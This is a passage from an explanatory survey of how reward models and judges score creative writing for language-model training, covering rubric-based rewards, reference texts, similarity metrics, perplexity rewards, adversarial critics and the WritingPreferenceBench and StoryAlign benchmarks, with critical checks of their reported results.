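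*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), also from Alibaba, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the reward model. The team trained a generative judge partly on more than 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters, and used the same random-reference method to train a policy. The policy trained with the generative judge won 62.7% of the comparisons. The generative judge was also more accurate than the team's scalar model, at 68.3% against 54.1%, whereas in *Writing-Zero* the scalar model was more accurate. The difference in data may explain this, since the *Writing-Zero* scalar model had about 20 times as many training pairs as the generative judge. In LitBench, however, written reasons lowered accuracy.

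Some developers add fixed rules to the judge's verdict. In *UniCreative*, a project with Baidu, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that lists criteria for each prompt, such as a plot twist and atmosphere for a scary story. A response earns 2 points if it beats a random response from the same group and loses 2 points otherwise. A novel without a written plan loses 5 points, as does a poem with one. A response can lose up to 5 more points if it is a long-form piece that is too short or a short-form piece that is too long. A favourable verdict is worth only 4 points more than an unfavourable one, so either penalty can outweigh it. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash, a released model, also use fixed rules to overrule their judge. The Alibaba and Baidu papers, by contrast, present research methods, and the companies may train their products differently.

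### Turning a checklist into a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI replaced the overall verdict with a checklist for each prompt. For each medicine or science question, they gave a language model a reference answer and had it write at least seven criteria, each understandable without outside knowledge. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours, the rubric requires the response to apply the right formula, recommend about 150 milliequivalents, and explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

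Each criterion belongs to one of four categories, which set its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. A pitfall is a common mistake, and the response earns the weight by avoiding it. An LLM judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Dividing by the total keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. In a second version, the judge gets the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version did better overall, but its score is harder to trace back to the criteria.

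Gunjal and colleagues trained a small policy with these rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring rubrics written by physicians. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric. A further experiment, which trained on some HealthBench prompts and tested on others, suggests where such gains come from.

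| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating by the judge | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer without a rubric gives most of the improvement over the direct rating, and a rubric without a reference answer does about as well. Using both adds another four points. The test favours rubric training somewhat, because HealthBench scores responses with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with definite answers, the gain over direct rating was 7%.

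Rubrics written for each prompt gave better results than one set of four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) used for every question. The weights seem to matter less, since a policy trained without the category labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

Rubrics also make the standard easier to change. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that when a developer's safety rules change, preference data collected under the old rules may have to be replaced, whereas a list of criteria only needs editing. Rubrics can supplement a verifier as well. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining a verifiable reward for closed problems with a rubric for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

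### A rubric for a persuasive essay

In the town debating whether to close its high street to cars, the shopkeeper and the traffic engineer each submit an essay in favour, and a judge checks both against five criteria. The weights below follow Gunjal and colleagues' scale, with one set suited to a briefing for the council and the other to a speech at a public meeting.

| Criterion | Weight for a briefing | Weight for a speech | Shopkeeper | Engineer |
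|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the position in the first paragraph | 0.7 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Supports the claim about trade with evidence from several towns | 1.0 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Answers the objection about deliveries and disabled drivers | 1.0 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Needs no specialist knowledge to follow | 0.7 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Describes a case that residents will recognise | 0.3 | 0.7 | yes | no |

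Both sets of weights add up to 3.7. As a briefing, the shopkeeper's essay scores (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 3.7, or 0.46, and the engineer's scores (1.0 + 1.0) / 3.7, or 0.54. As a speech, the shopkeeper's scores 0.73 and the engineer's 0.27. The judge gives the same ten answers in both cases, so the winner changes only because the weights do. A rubric can specify the purpose, which an ordinary preference label leaves open. But somebody has to choose the weights, and they can't do that from the essays alone.

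Yes-or-no answers also discard information. Suppose the shopkeeper mentions that vans could deliver before nine but ignores disabled drivers. If the judge can give partial credit and awards 0.3 for this, her briefing score rises to (1.7 + 0.3) / 3.7, or 0.54, and the two essays tie. Small differences in how generously a judge gives partial credit would then decide which essay wins.

### Style is harder to put in a list

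Checklists carry over well to the explicit requirements of a writing task. An LLM judge can usually tell whether a story has a first-person narrator or ends on the image the prompt asked for. Reference answers carry over less well, because a story that leaves out the reference story's plot twist may be just as good or better, while a medical response that leaves out a necessary dose is worse.

A yes-or-no criterion also records whether something is present, not how well it is done. A clichéd twist satisfies "contains a twist" as fully as a brilliant one. "Contains a surprising and well-prepared twist" is closer to what readers want, but the judge then has to decide what is surprising, and readers may disagree about that. *EvoRubric* (2026) avoids this problem by having a reviewing model reject any criterion that rests on aesthetic judgement, such as "beautiful prose" or "captivating style".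 The model also rejects criteria that reward length the user didn't ask for. Excluding aesthetic criteria should make the judge's answers more consistent, but a plain story and a beautifully written one could then get the same score.

The alternative is to grade each criterion on a scale. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes what the score ranges mean for each criterion, and its judge comments on strengths and possible improvements. Rubrics for human writers also use scales, with mixed success. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reproduces a Korean essay rubric with 16 criteria and 100 points: 40 for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression. Some of its scales describe three levels, and others only the two ends. For creative content, the printed options are 10 for yes and 0 for no. A scale like this leaves most of the judgement to the rater, so the disagreements among readers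 described in the last section recur within the criterion.

### Learning to write the rubric

Experts are expensive, and a model that generates a rubric from the prompt alone may miss what readers care about. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues used preference pairs to generate rubrics. They gave a language model a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and asked it for criteria that would explain the choice. Some criteria are *hard rules*, which cover the prompt's explicit requirements, and others are *principles*, which cover less explicit qualities such as sound reasoning. In one example, the prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The chosen response negates "delighted", the rejected one negates "hear", and one of the resulting principles is to preserve the original meaning while negating it.

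The researchers then had the model judge the pair again with the rubric, and kept the rubric only if the model made the labelled choice. This filter doesn't test whether a criterion was the reason for the choice. If the chosen poem happens to mention the sea, the criterion "mentions the sea" would pass. Liu and colleagues use the surviving rubrics to train a generator that gets only the prompt, so such accidents should mostly average out over tens of thousands of pairs. A consistent bias in the labels would remain. For the science and medical prompts, other reward models had chosen the best and worst responses, so those rubrics partly explain those models' preferences.

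*OpenRubrics* trains the rubric generator and the judge separately, by imitation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, went on to train the two against each other's output with reinforcement learning. They call the system Rubric-ARM. After a start by imitation, training alternates between two steps:

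1. The rubric generator stays fixed while the judge learns. The judge earns a point if its verdict matches the human or machine label, and extra reward for addressing every criterion.
2. The judge stays fixed while the rubric generator learns. A rubric earns a point if it leads the judge to the labelled choice.

Training the rubric generator first, rather than the judge, lowered the average score on a set of reward-model benchmarks from 74.8 to 72.4. Early in training, the judge may reach the wrong verdict even with a good rubric, so its verdicts are an unreliable training signal for the generator.

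One test prompt asks whether a thumb war is violent. One response discusses armed conflict, and the other describes thumb wars as a harmless pastime. One rival judge chose the response about armed conflict, and another produced a confused evaluation with no decision. Rubric-ARM's first hard rule was that the response must say whether a thumb war is violent, and its judge correctly chose the response about the pastime. The rubric helped here by making the judge check whether each response answered the question, which is different from recognising good prose.

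*Aligning Autoresearch* describes a way to improve rubrics without training the model that generates them. For a section of a scientific paper, a model designs four to six criteria specific to that paper, with weights that add up to 1. The system scores a human-written and a model-written version of the section and collects the cases with the worst gaps between them. A model then revises the instructions for designing rubrics, checking for faults such as a rubric that keeps rewarding fluent text with too much in it. This method assumes the human version deserves the higher score.

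Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM to train a policy. It labelled pairs of the policy's own responses, and they kept only pairs that got the same label whichever response came first, to reduce position bias. After several rounds, the policy's score on the Creative Writing Benchmark rose from 37.4 to 39.3, while a policy trained with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards* reached 38.8. On the creative tasks in WildBench, a collection of real user requests, Rubric-ARM raised the score from 50.1 to 57.3, compared with 57.0 for the same training with the *OpenRubrics* judge. These results suggest that rubrics can improve creative writing as these benchmarks measure it, but Rubric-ARM's more elaborate way of learning them has so far made little difference.

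## Can a text be scored by comparing it with examples?

It is easier to give a paragraph by Marilynne Robinson as an example of good writing than to write a rubric that captures what makes it good. Examiners already use example texts to score essays, and researchers have recently found several ways to derive a reward from them.

### Anchor scripts and comparative judgement

An anchor script, or anchor paper, is an essay with a known score that shows examiners what the score means. Under rating instructions from New York's state education department (NYSED), a trainer takes raters through anchor papers ordered from high to low within each score level, and the raters then practise on five more papers. Scorers for the US national school assessment also get anchor papers, along with practice and qualifying sets, according to NCES's *Training Packets*. The anchors partly define the scale, since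 what counts as a "well-developed argument" may differ between ten-year-olds and school leavers. Yet *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* notes that little research has examined how to choose them.

In comparative judgement, judges see two essays at a time and pick the better one, without using score levels. A Bradley-Terry model then turns their choices into a scale. Since Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, scores from two sessions are comparable only if some essays appear in both. For this reason, No More Marking's *How to add public anchors to an in-house task* tells schools to add essays from earlier sessions, and doing so puts their pupils on a national writing scale.

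The usual measure of quality for these scales is scale separation reliability, an estimate of how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between essays rather than chance. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. That means 750 judgements for 150 essays, since each judgement covers two. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

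The reliability estimate can be much too high when software chooses the pairs. Adaptive systems pair essays whose scores look similar so far, because those comparisons seem the most informative. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, got a reliability of 0.97 for English essays this way. When judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, the figure was 0.82. A non-adaptive study gave only 0.70, but its scores correlated slightly better with an examiner's marks, so the higher figure did not mean better measurement. Adaptive pairing probably inflates the estimate because an essay that wins a few early comparisons by luck moves up the scale and is then rarely compared with the essays it passed. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* adds that the estimate can also be too high when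 raters apply different standards, as readers of fiction often do.

An LLM can replace the human judges. *LCES* (2025) describes a system in which an LLM uses a rubric to compare pairs of essays, judging each pair in both orders. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The system trains a ranking model on these results, and the model then scores each essay.

### A judge with a reference text

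Comparing all responses with one another takes too many judgements during training. A cheaper method is to show a judge each new response next to a fixed reference text, as the developers of Step 3.5 Flash do, and ask which is better:

score(response) = P(judge prefers the response to the reference)

The reference works best if it is about as good as the responses. Suppose response A's Bradley-Terry score is 0.8 higher than response B's, so readers prefer A 69% of the time. A beats a reference halfway between them 60% of the time, and B beats it 40% of the time. If the reference is 4 points lower, A beats it 98.8% of the time and B 97.3%, so telling A and B apart takes about 15 times as many comparisons.

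*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports a similar effect when LLM judges rank models by comparing each with a reference model. Choosing a good reference reduced the noise in the ranking by up to 0.19 correlation points, but even with the best reference, 39% of test items produced ties. The paper recommends against using the strongest or weakest models as references. To rank three or fewer models, it recommends comparing them directly, which takes no more judgements than using an outside reference.

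A fixed reference can also become too weak as the policy improves. *Writing-Zero* avoids this with its temporary references, but then the standard no longer comes from an outside example.

### Similarity to a reference

A program can also measure how close a response is to a reference. ROUGE-L, a metric from research on summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have m and n words and the sequence has L, the score is 2L / (m + n). BERTScore instead compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Authorship embeddings are used to compare style, and come from a network trained to give similar lists to texts by the same author.

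Suppose the reference is a short paragraph about the lighthouse keeper's last night at work, and ROUGE-L scores two other paragraphs against it.

| | Paragraph | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The keeper climbed the stairs for the last time and lit the lamp. Below him the sea was black. | 1.00 |
| Imitation | The keeper climbed the steps for the final time and lit the lantern. Below him the sea was dark. | 0.79 |
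| Original | He had already packed the kettle. At dusk he unpacked it, made tea for two, and poured the second cup into the sea. | 0.29 |

The imitation shares 15 of its 19 words with the reference, so it scores 30/38. The original shares only six words ("the" three times, "for", "and" and "sea"), so it scores 12/42. Yet many readers would prefer the original to an imitation that only swaps in four synonyms. Comparing embeddings instead of words doesn't solve the problem. The imitation would still score high, because "lantern" is close in meaning to "lamp".

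In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues report a case in which BERTScore gave a bad response a higher score than a good one. The prompt asked for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition to save *The Exorcist*, a cancelled television series. One response spent 688 words explaining, among other things, that a petition can't save a work of fiction. Another used 58 words to urge people to sign. Human raters gave the first response 1 out of 5 and the second 4, but their BERTScores were 0.82 and 0.80.

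The same group trained a network to do better. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, call it PrefBERT. It has only 150 million parameters and learned from 19,000 examples, each with a reference, a response and a quality rating from 1 to 5. The network turns the reference and response together into one embedding h and computes

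score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The target is (rating − 1)/4, so a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 5 becomes 1. Training minimises the squared difference between score and target. An early version gave the two *Exorcist* responses 0.45 and 0.82, in line with the human ratings.

Li and colleagues compared rewards by training the same small model in several ways on explanations, instructions and other long-form tasks. Four of the researchers then rated responses to a sample of 150 prompts without knowing which model had produced each response.

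| Training | Responses rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 38% |
| Direct imitation of the references | 13% |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 42% |
| BERTScore as reward | 41% |
| Reward model that sees no reference | 32% |
| PrefBERT as reward | 51% |

The overall figure for PrefBERT is probably too low, since it should lie within the range for the three datasets, which was 55% to 60%. The references were of mixed quality, with some taken from casual Reddit answers and others from an older OpenAI model. Training a model to imitate them directly reproduced their faults, including vague answers and "I don't know", while using PrefBERT with the same references gave much better results. That advantage comes from the quality ratings, so the result supports combining a reference with human judgement more than it supports similarity scoring.

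### Predicting what the author wrote

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, reward a plan for making a real author's text easier to predict. The policy gets an outline of a novel, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. From these it generates a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the original model then computes the *perplexity* of the author's actual chapter, with and without the plan. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about each next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. The improvement is

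I = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

If the plan lowers the real chapter's perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement, I, is 1.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above 2%. The thresholds are low because, before training, the average plan made the real chapter slightly harder to predict.

The researchers trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books and tested on four others. The frozen model wrote chapters from the plans, and people who work in creative writing compared the results. The estimated probability that they would prefer a chapter based on the trained policy's plan was 76.5% when the alternative was written without a plan, and 64.7% when it was based on an untrained model's plan. Each percentage rests on only 20 judgements, so chance could easily explain the 64.7%. The correlation between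 perplexity improvement and readers' choices was 0.33 over 60 comparisons, which suggests that the reward tracks quality only weakly.

The policy can't copy the real chapter because it has no access to it while planning. But the reward favours the plot the author chose. If a lighthouse keeper leaves the lamp burning in the real chapter, a plan in which he smashes it will probably get a low reward, even if that would make a better story.

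### Passing for the expert

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a *critic* alongside the policy. The critic gets an expert's text and the policy's text for the same prompt, and either picks one as the expert's or outputs a tie.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's text | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's text | 0 | 1 |
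| Tie | t | u |

The researchers choose t and u between 0 and 1. A critic that can't tell the texts apart earns 0.5 on average by guessing. If t is 0.55, one of the values they tested, the critic does better to declare a tie unless its chance of being right is above 55%. When it declares a tie, the policy gets a fixed reward instead of a random one. The same language model serves as both critic and policy, and training includes old answers so that the critic can still spot earlier faults. Without the old answers, the smallest model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

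Maths answers can be checked, so these problems show how well the critic replaces a verifier. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 44.2% of them before training, 57.5% after training with the critic and 66.2% after training with a verifier. The critic therefore provided more than half of the gain from training with a verifier, though it learned from expert answers.

For poetry, GPT-5 compared the same model's poems with expert poems, considering literary quality and how well each followed the prompt.

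| Training | Wins against the expert poem |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Direct imitation | 5.9% |
| Reward for making the expert poem more likely | 3.9% |
| Reward from the critic | 25.0% |

The likelihood reward in this table is close to Gurung and Lapata's method. It may work badly for poetry because many different poems fit a short prompt, so planning hardly makes any particular poem more likely. A synopsis and character sheets constrain a novel's next chapter much more than a short prompt constrains a poem. The critic's large advantage is encouraging, but Cai and colleagues did not have human readers judge the poems.

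### What the choice of examples fixes

Examples can limit how good the policy gets. ROUGE-L gives its highest score only to a copy of the reference, so a better text always scores lower. A judge can prefer a response to the reference, but once the policy's responses always beat the reference, the reward stops distinguishing good responses from excellent ones. The critic is rewarded for picking the expert's text, even when the policy's is better. If the policy's poems were reliably better than the expert's, the critic would get the most reward by picking the worse poem, and the policy would be penalised for writing better ones.

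The small models in these experiments are far from this limit. Even the best model's poems lose to the expert poem three times in four, and Gurung and Lapata found in early trials that readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter. For a stronger policy, the developer would need better examples or a judge that can score the policy's text above the example.

With several examples, the range of styles also depends on how the program combines the similarities. If one example is spare and the other ornate, a spare response might have a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second, while a compromise has 0.6 to both. Averaging gives the compromise the higher score, 0.6 against 0.5, and pushes the policy towards a blend of the two styles. Counting only the closest example gives the spare response 0.9 and the compromise 0.6, which lets the policy write in either style. Neither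 rule rewards a good style that is missing from the examples.

A critic can encourage surface imitation too, because it can use any difference between the policy's text and the expert's to tell them apart. If the expert poems happen to have no titles, the policy can score higher by dropping its titles. It can also score higher by dropping clichés, which is more useful. Passing for an expert therefore improves a text only if readers care about the differences the critic was detecting.

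### Models trained on one author

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared human and machine imitations of 50 famous authors, and their results suggest that trained readers do care. The writers and the models got the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. The excerpts that the models wrote with only these examples in the prompt had the telltale marks of machine prose, and the detector Pangram flagged 97% of those excerpts.

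The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They cut the author's complete works into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. Each copy learned to produce the excerpts from their descriptions. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned models' excerpts as machine-written. Before fine-tuning, trained readers tended to reject excerpts that Pangram classified as machine-written, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After fine-tuning, it accounted for a statistically insignificant 1.3%.

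Both groups preferred the fine-tuned models more strongly on style than on writing quality. For style, readers saw a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt that matched it more closely. The predicted rate of choosing the fine-tuned model's excerpt was 74% for trained readers and 80% for general readers. On writing quality, the two groups combined preferred the model for 28 of the 30 authors. The amount of text by an author made no clear difference. Fine-tuning and generation cost a median of $81 per author.

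This is direct imitation without a reward, which did badly in the experiments with smaller models. But GPT-4o was a far more capable model, and its training texts were published prose by a single author, each with a detailed description of the content. The good results didn't come from copying, since the ROUGE-L scores between the models' excerpts and the authors' own ranged from 0.16 to 0.23, lower than for the original lighthouse paragraph above. A reward for overlapping words would have given low scores to excerpts that readers liked.

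The human competitors were graduate-trained writers imitating the authors, so the study doesn't show that readers prefer the machine to Robinson. The excerpts were at most 450 words long, and each fine-tuned model contributed only one, so the results for individual authors are uncertain. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers after fine-tuning. In interviews, many writers who learned that they had preferred the machine's work said that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it, which a reward model can't score from the text alone.

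## How accurate are these models when the easy cues are removed?

A reward model can agree with readers for reasons that have little to do with good writing. If the worse response in most pairs contains a false claim or ignores the request, the model can usually pick the better one just by catching those faults. Reward models reach about 95% accuracy on the objective tasks in RewardBench, a general test that emphasises safety, facts and instruction following. *Beyond Correctness*, by researchers at ByteDance and the open-source community M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test meant to leave out such easy cues.

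### How WritingPreferenceBench works

The benchmark has 1,800 preference pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres, from poetry to functional documents such as product manuals. Two creative writing instructors drafted short briefs for 51 categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. The prompts include requests for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator and an argumentative essay of at least 800 words. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

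Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours, then scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the response was creative and fit to publish, a 2 that it was competent but predictable, a 1 that it was formulaic, and a 0 that it was fundamentally flawed. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths did not differ too much.

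Researchers tested seven reward models and 14 LLM judges. The scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and the judges 53.9%, while one generative reward model reached 81.8% in English. They conclude that ordinary reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and that judging subjective quality may require reasoning before the verdict.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
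| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

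### Checking the conclusions against the results

The abstract compares the scalar models' average with the best single generative result. The six generative results average 64.6%, still 12 points above the scalar average, but most of that lead comes from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two generative models average 58.1%, slightly below RM-Mistral, a scalar model, at 59.1%.

The paper also describes the scalar models' accuracy as statistically indistinguishable from chance. A model that guesses will score between about 47% and 53% on 1,200 pairs 95% of the time, and between 46% and 54% on 600 pairs. RM-Mistral's 62.6% is far above these ranges and OpenAI's o3 is well below them in Chinese, so neither model was guessing. Something consistently led o3 to choose the texts that the annotators liked less, and an average over many models hides this.

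Position bias is one possible cause. *EnGRICH* tests its judges on LitBench's pairs in both orders, but *Beyond Correctness* does not mention swapping the order. If the preferred text came first more often than second, a judge that favours the first response would score too high, and one that favours the second would score too low. This could affect both the 81.8% and the 42%. Scalar models score each response separately, so the order does not affect their results.

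At least one row of the results is probably wrong. In English, AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have the same average, the same standard deviation and the same scores in seven of the eight genres. In the other genre, they score 48.0% and 49.0%. Two models from different companies, one of them built for mathematics, are very unlikely to match this closely by chance. The January 2026 revision still has both rows, and Xu and colleagues reprinted the Skywork-Gemma row in February. If that row belongs to AceMath, the paper has no English evidence for its claim that larger scalar models do no better, because Skywork-Gemma is the only large one.

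The evidence that models are very unstable across genres is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives an accuracy range of 18.2% to 81.8%. Among the reward models, both figures come from Chinese poetry, where the percentages fit a sample of only 11 pairs. If so, AceMath got two right and Skywork-Gemma got nine. A model that guessed would land at least that far from half about 7% of the time, so one or two of the 21 models should do so by luck. English scripts are better evidence of a real weakness. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges chose the annotators' preferred script less than half the time, although this genre has only about 23 pairs and a few odd scripts could have misled all the judges.

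The most serious problem is length, which the benchmark was supposed to control. In English, preferred responses average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long responses accounts for much of the difference. The researchers take the wide spread of lengths among preferred texts as a sign that creative writing varies in length, but the annotators or the prompts may also have rewarded length. Under the scoring guidelines, annotators check explicit constraints such as word count, so a 500-word answer to the 800-word essay prompt should lose marks. The paper doesn't include a baseline that always picks the longer text, which would show how much length matters. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and again describes them as matched for length.

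WritingPreferenceBench probably still contains other easy cues. Its guidelines allow a score of 1 for a response in the wrong language or one with a subheading on every paragraph, and they ask whether factual claims are accurate. Preferred English responses average 2.9 points and rejected ones 1.6, so many pairs compare a text that an annotator would publish with one that has visible faults. The benchmark is harder than RewardBench, but it doesn't isolate taste. The low scores of many models are more worrying as a result, because these models failed to use even the cues that remained.

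### Choosing the best of four stories

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, built a benchmark of 1,133 sets, each with a premise and four stories. The model has to pick the best one, so guessing gives 25%. The labels come from three procedures:

- In 509 sets, one story is by a human writer on r/WritingPrompts and three are by language models. Annotators confirmed that the human story was the best.
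- In 394 sets, all four stories are machine-written and four LLM judges largely agreed on the ranking. Annotators checked it, and the judges' ranking stood if they couldn't decide.
- In 230 sets, all four stories are machine-written and the LLM judges disagreed. Annotators ranked these themselves.

The researchers also trained their own reward model, StoryReward, in two versions built on small open models.

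| Model | Best story chosen |
|---|---|
| QRM, a general scalar reward model | 14.9% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model trained on edits | 24.0% |
| ArmoRM, the best existing scalar reward model tested | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge, without further training | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 66.3% |
| StoryReward, Llama version | 61.4% |
| StoryReward, Qwen version | 75.0% |

These percentages look worse than they are to anyone used to pairs, because the model has to pick the best of four stories. The Bradley-Terry model extends to four items. If the three losing stories are equally strong and the winner is s times as strong, the winner is picked with probability s/(s + 3). GPT-4o's 66.3% then gives an s of about 5.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of 5.9/6.9, or 86%, on ordinary pairs. The true figure is somewhat lower if some sets are much easier than others. QRM's 14.9% is below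 the 25% expected from picking at random.

The low scores come largely from the sets with a human winner. One widely used method of scoring stories with an LLM was right on 94% of the sets with only machine-written stories and 54% of those where a human story was the labelled winner. The 94% overstates its accuracy, because LLM judges proposed many of the labels in the machine-only sets. Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to a bias towards machine-written stories, which is plausible, but the labelling may also contribute to it. The researchers assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators only to verify it. Of 600 such sets, they dropped 91 because annotators were unsure, and they report none in which an annotator preferred a machine story. General readers in the study of author imitations often preferred the machine's writing, so a blind ranking might have given a different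 result.

The ability to spot human writing also does not carry over easily from one collection to another. A model that could always recognise the human-written story would get at least 509 sets right, or 45%. The reward model trained on edits nearly always picked published fiction over machine imitations, but scored only 24% here. Xia and colleagues' first attempt, trained on pairs of human and machine stories, scored below 30%. They suspect it relied on superficial differences between the texts in its training data.

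They got better results by making the pairs harder to tell apart. For about 30,000 pairs, a language model damaged a human story in a limited way, such as by changing only the ending. For another 10,000, two models continued the same opening, and the continuation from the model that had seen the author's real one was labelled the winner. Leaving out the damaged stories reduced accuracy the most, from 75.0% to 69.9%. Leaving out 6,000 pairs labelled by readership figures lowered it by only 1.1 points, though there were far fewer of them.

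In another test, a single model wrote all the stories, 16 for each of about 100 premises, so human authorship could not serve as a cue. Human annotators ranked the stories. When StoryReward and another reward model each selected a story, the annotators ranked StoryReward's choice lower in fewer than 30% of cases. This is good evidence that the training helped, but StoryReward may have found a shortcut of its own, because it picks stories with more extreme variation in sentence length than the benchmark's preferred stories.

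All the general judges in these two benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may be more accurate, so the percentages will probably go out of date sooner than the comparisons between methods.

### Do written reasons improve the verdict?

*Beyond Correctness* credits reasoning for the success of its best model, but its own results are mixed. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B and RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B are about the same size and both write reasons before their verdicts, yet their accuracy in English differs by 25 points. OpenAI's o3 also reasons first, and it scores nine points below the weaker of the two. Across the LLM judges, the paper finds practically no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy.

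In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across different preferences, scalar models do better on writing. One scalar model scored 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning, while a generative model scored 62.4% on writing and 65.7% on reasoning. *RMGAP* suggests that irrelevant variation in the format and phrasing of long responses distracts generative models. But its writing responses average about 1,450 tokens, similar to the texts in WritingPreferenceBench, so length can't explain why the two benchmarks disagree.

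Both comparisons are weak because the models differ in much more than whether they write reasons. A fair test would train one model on the same labels with and without reasons. LitBench came close to this and found that reasons lowered agreement with Reddit's voters by six points.

*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) describes a similar test on 263,911 stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. Two language models scored each story on 14 criteria, such as pacing and character development, and a third model combined their comments into a review. The researchers then trained two versions of each of three small models to produce these reviews. One version learned to write the review directly, and the other learned to write out the two scoring models' raw assessments first.

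The versions with this reasoning finished only 86% to 91% of their reviews, while those without it finished nearly all of them. In most of the failures, the model got stuck in a loop, in one case repeating the same observation about a story's opening 703 times. About 96% of the loops occurred on three criteria that call for listing examples, most often pacing. In a smaller test, making the sampling more random cut the loop rate from 14.5% to 4.5% but slightly reduced agreement with the reference scores.

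The reasoning did contain useful information. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily than small ones. On stories where a reasoning-trained model completed the review both with and without written reasoning, the reasoning raised agreement by 0.042. The model trained without reasoning still had higher agreement overall, at 0.52 against 0.49, although it was scored on more stories. All the reference scores came from language models, so the study shows how reasoning affects agreement with a machine reviewer, but not whether it brings a judge closer to human readers.

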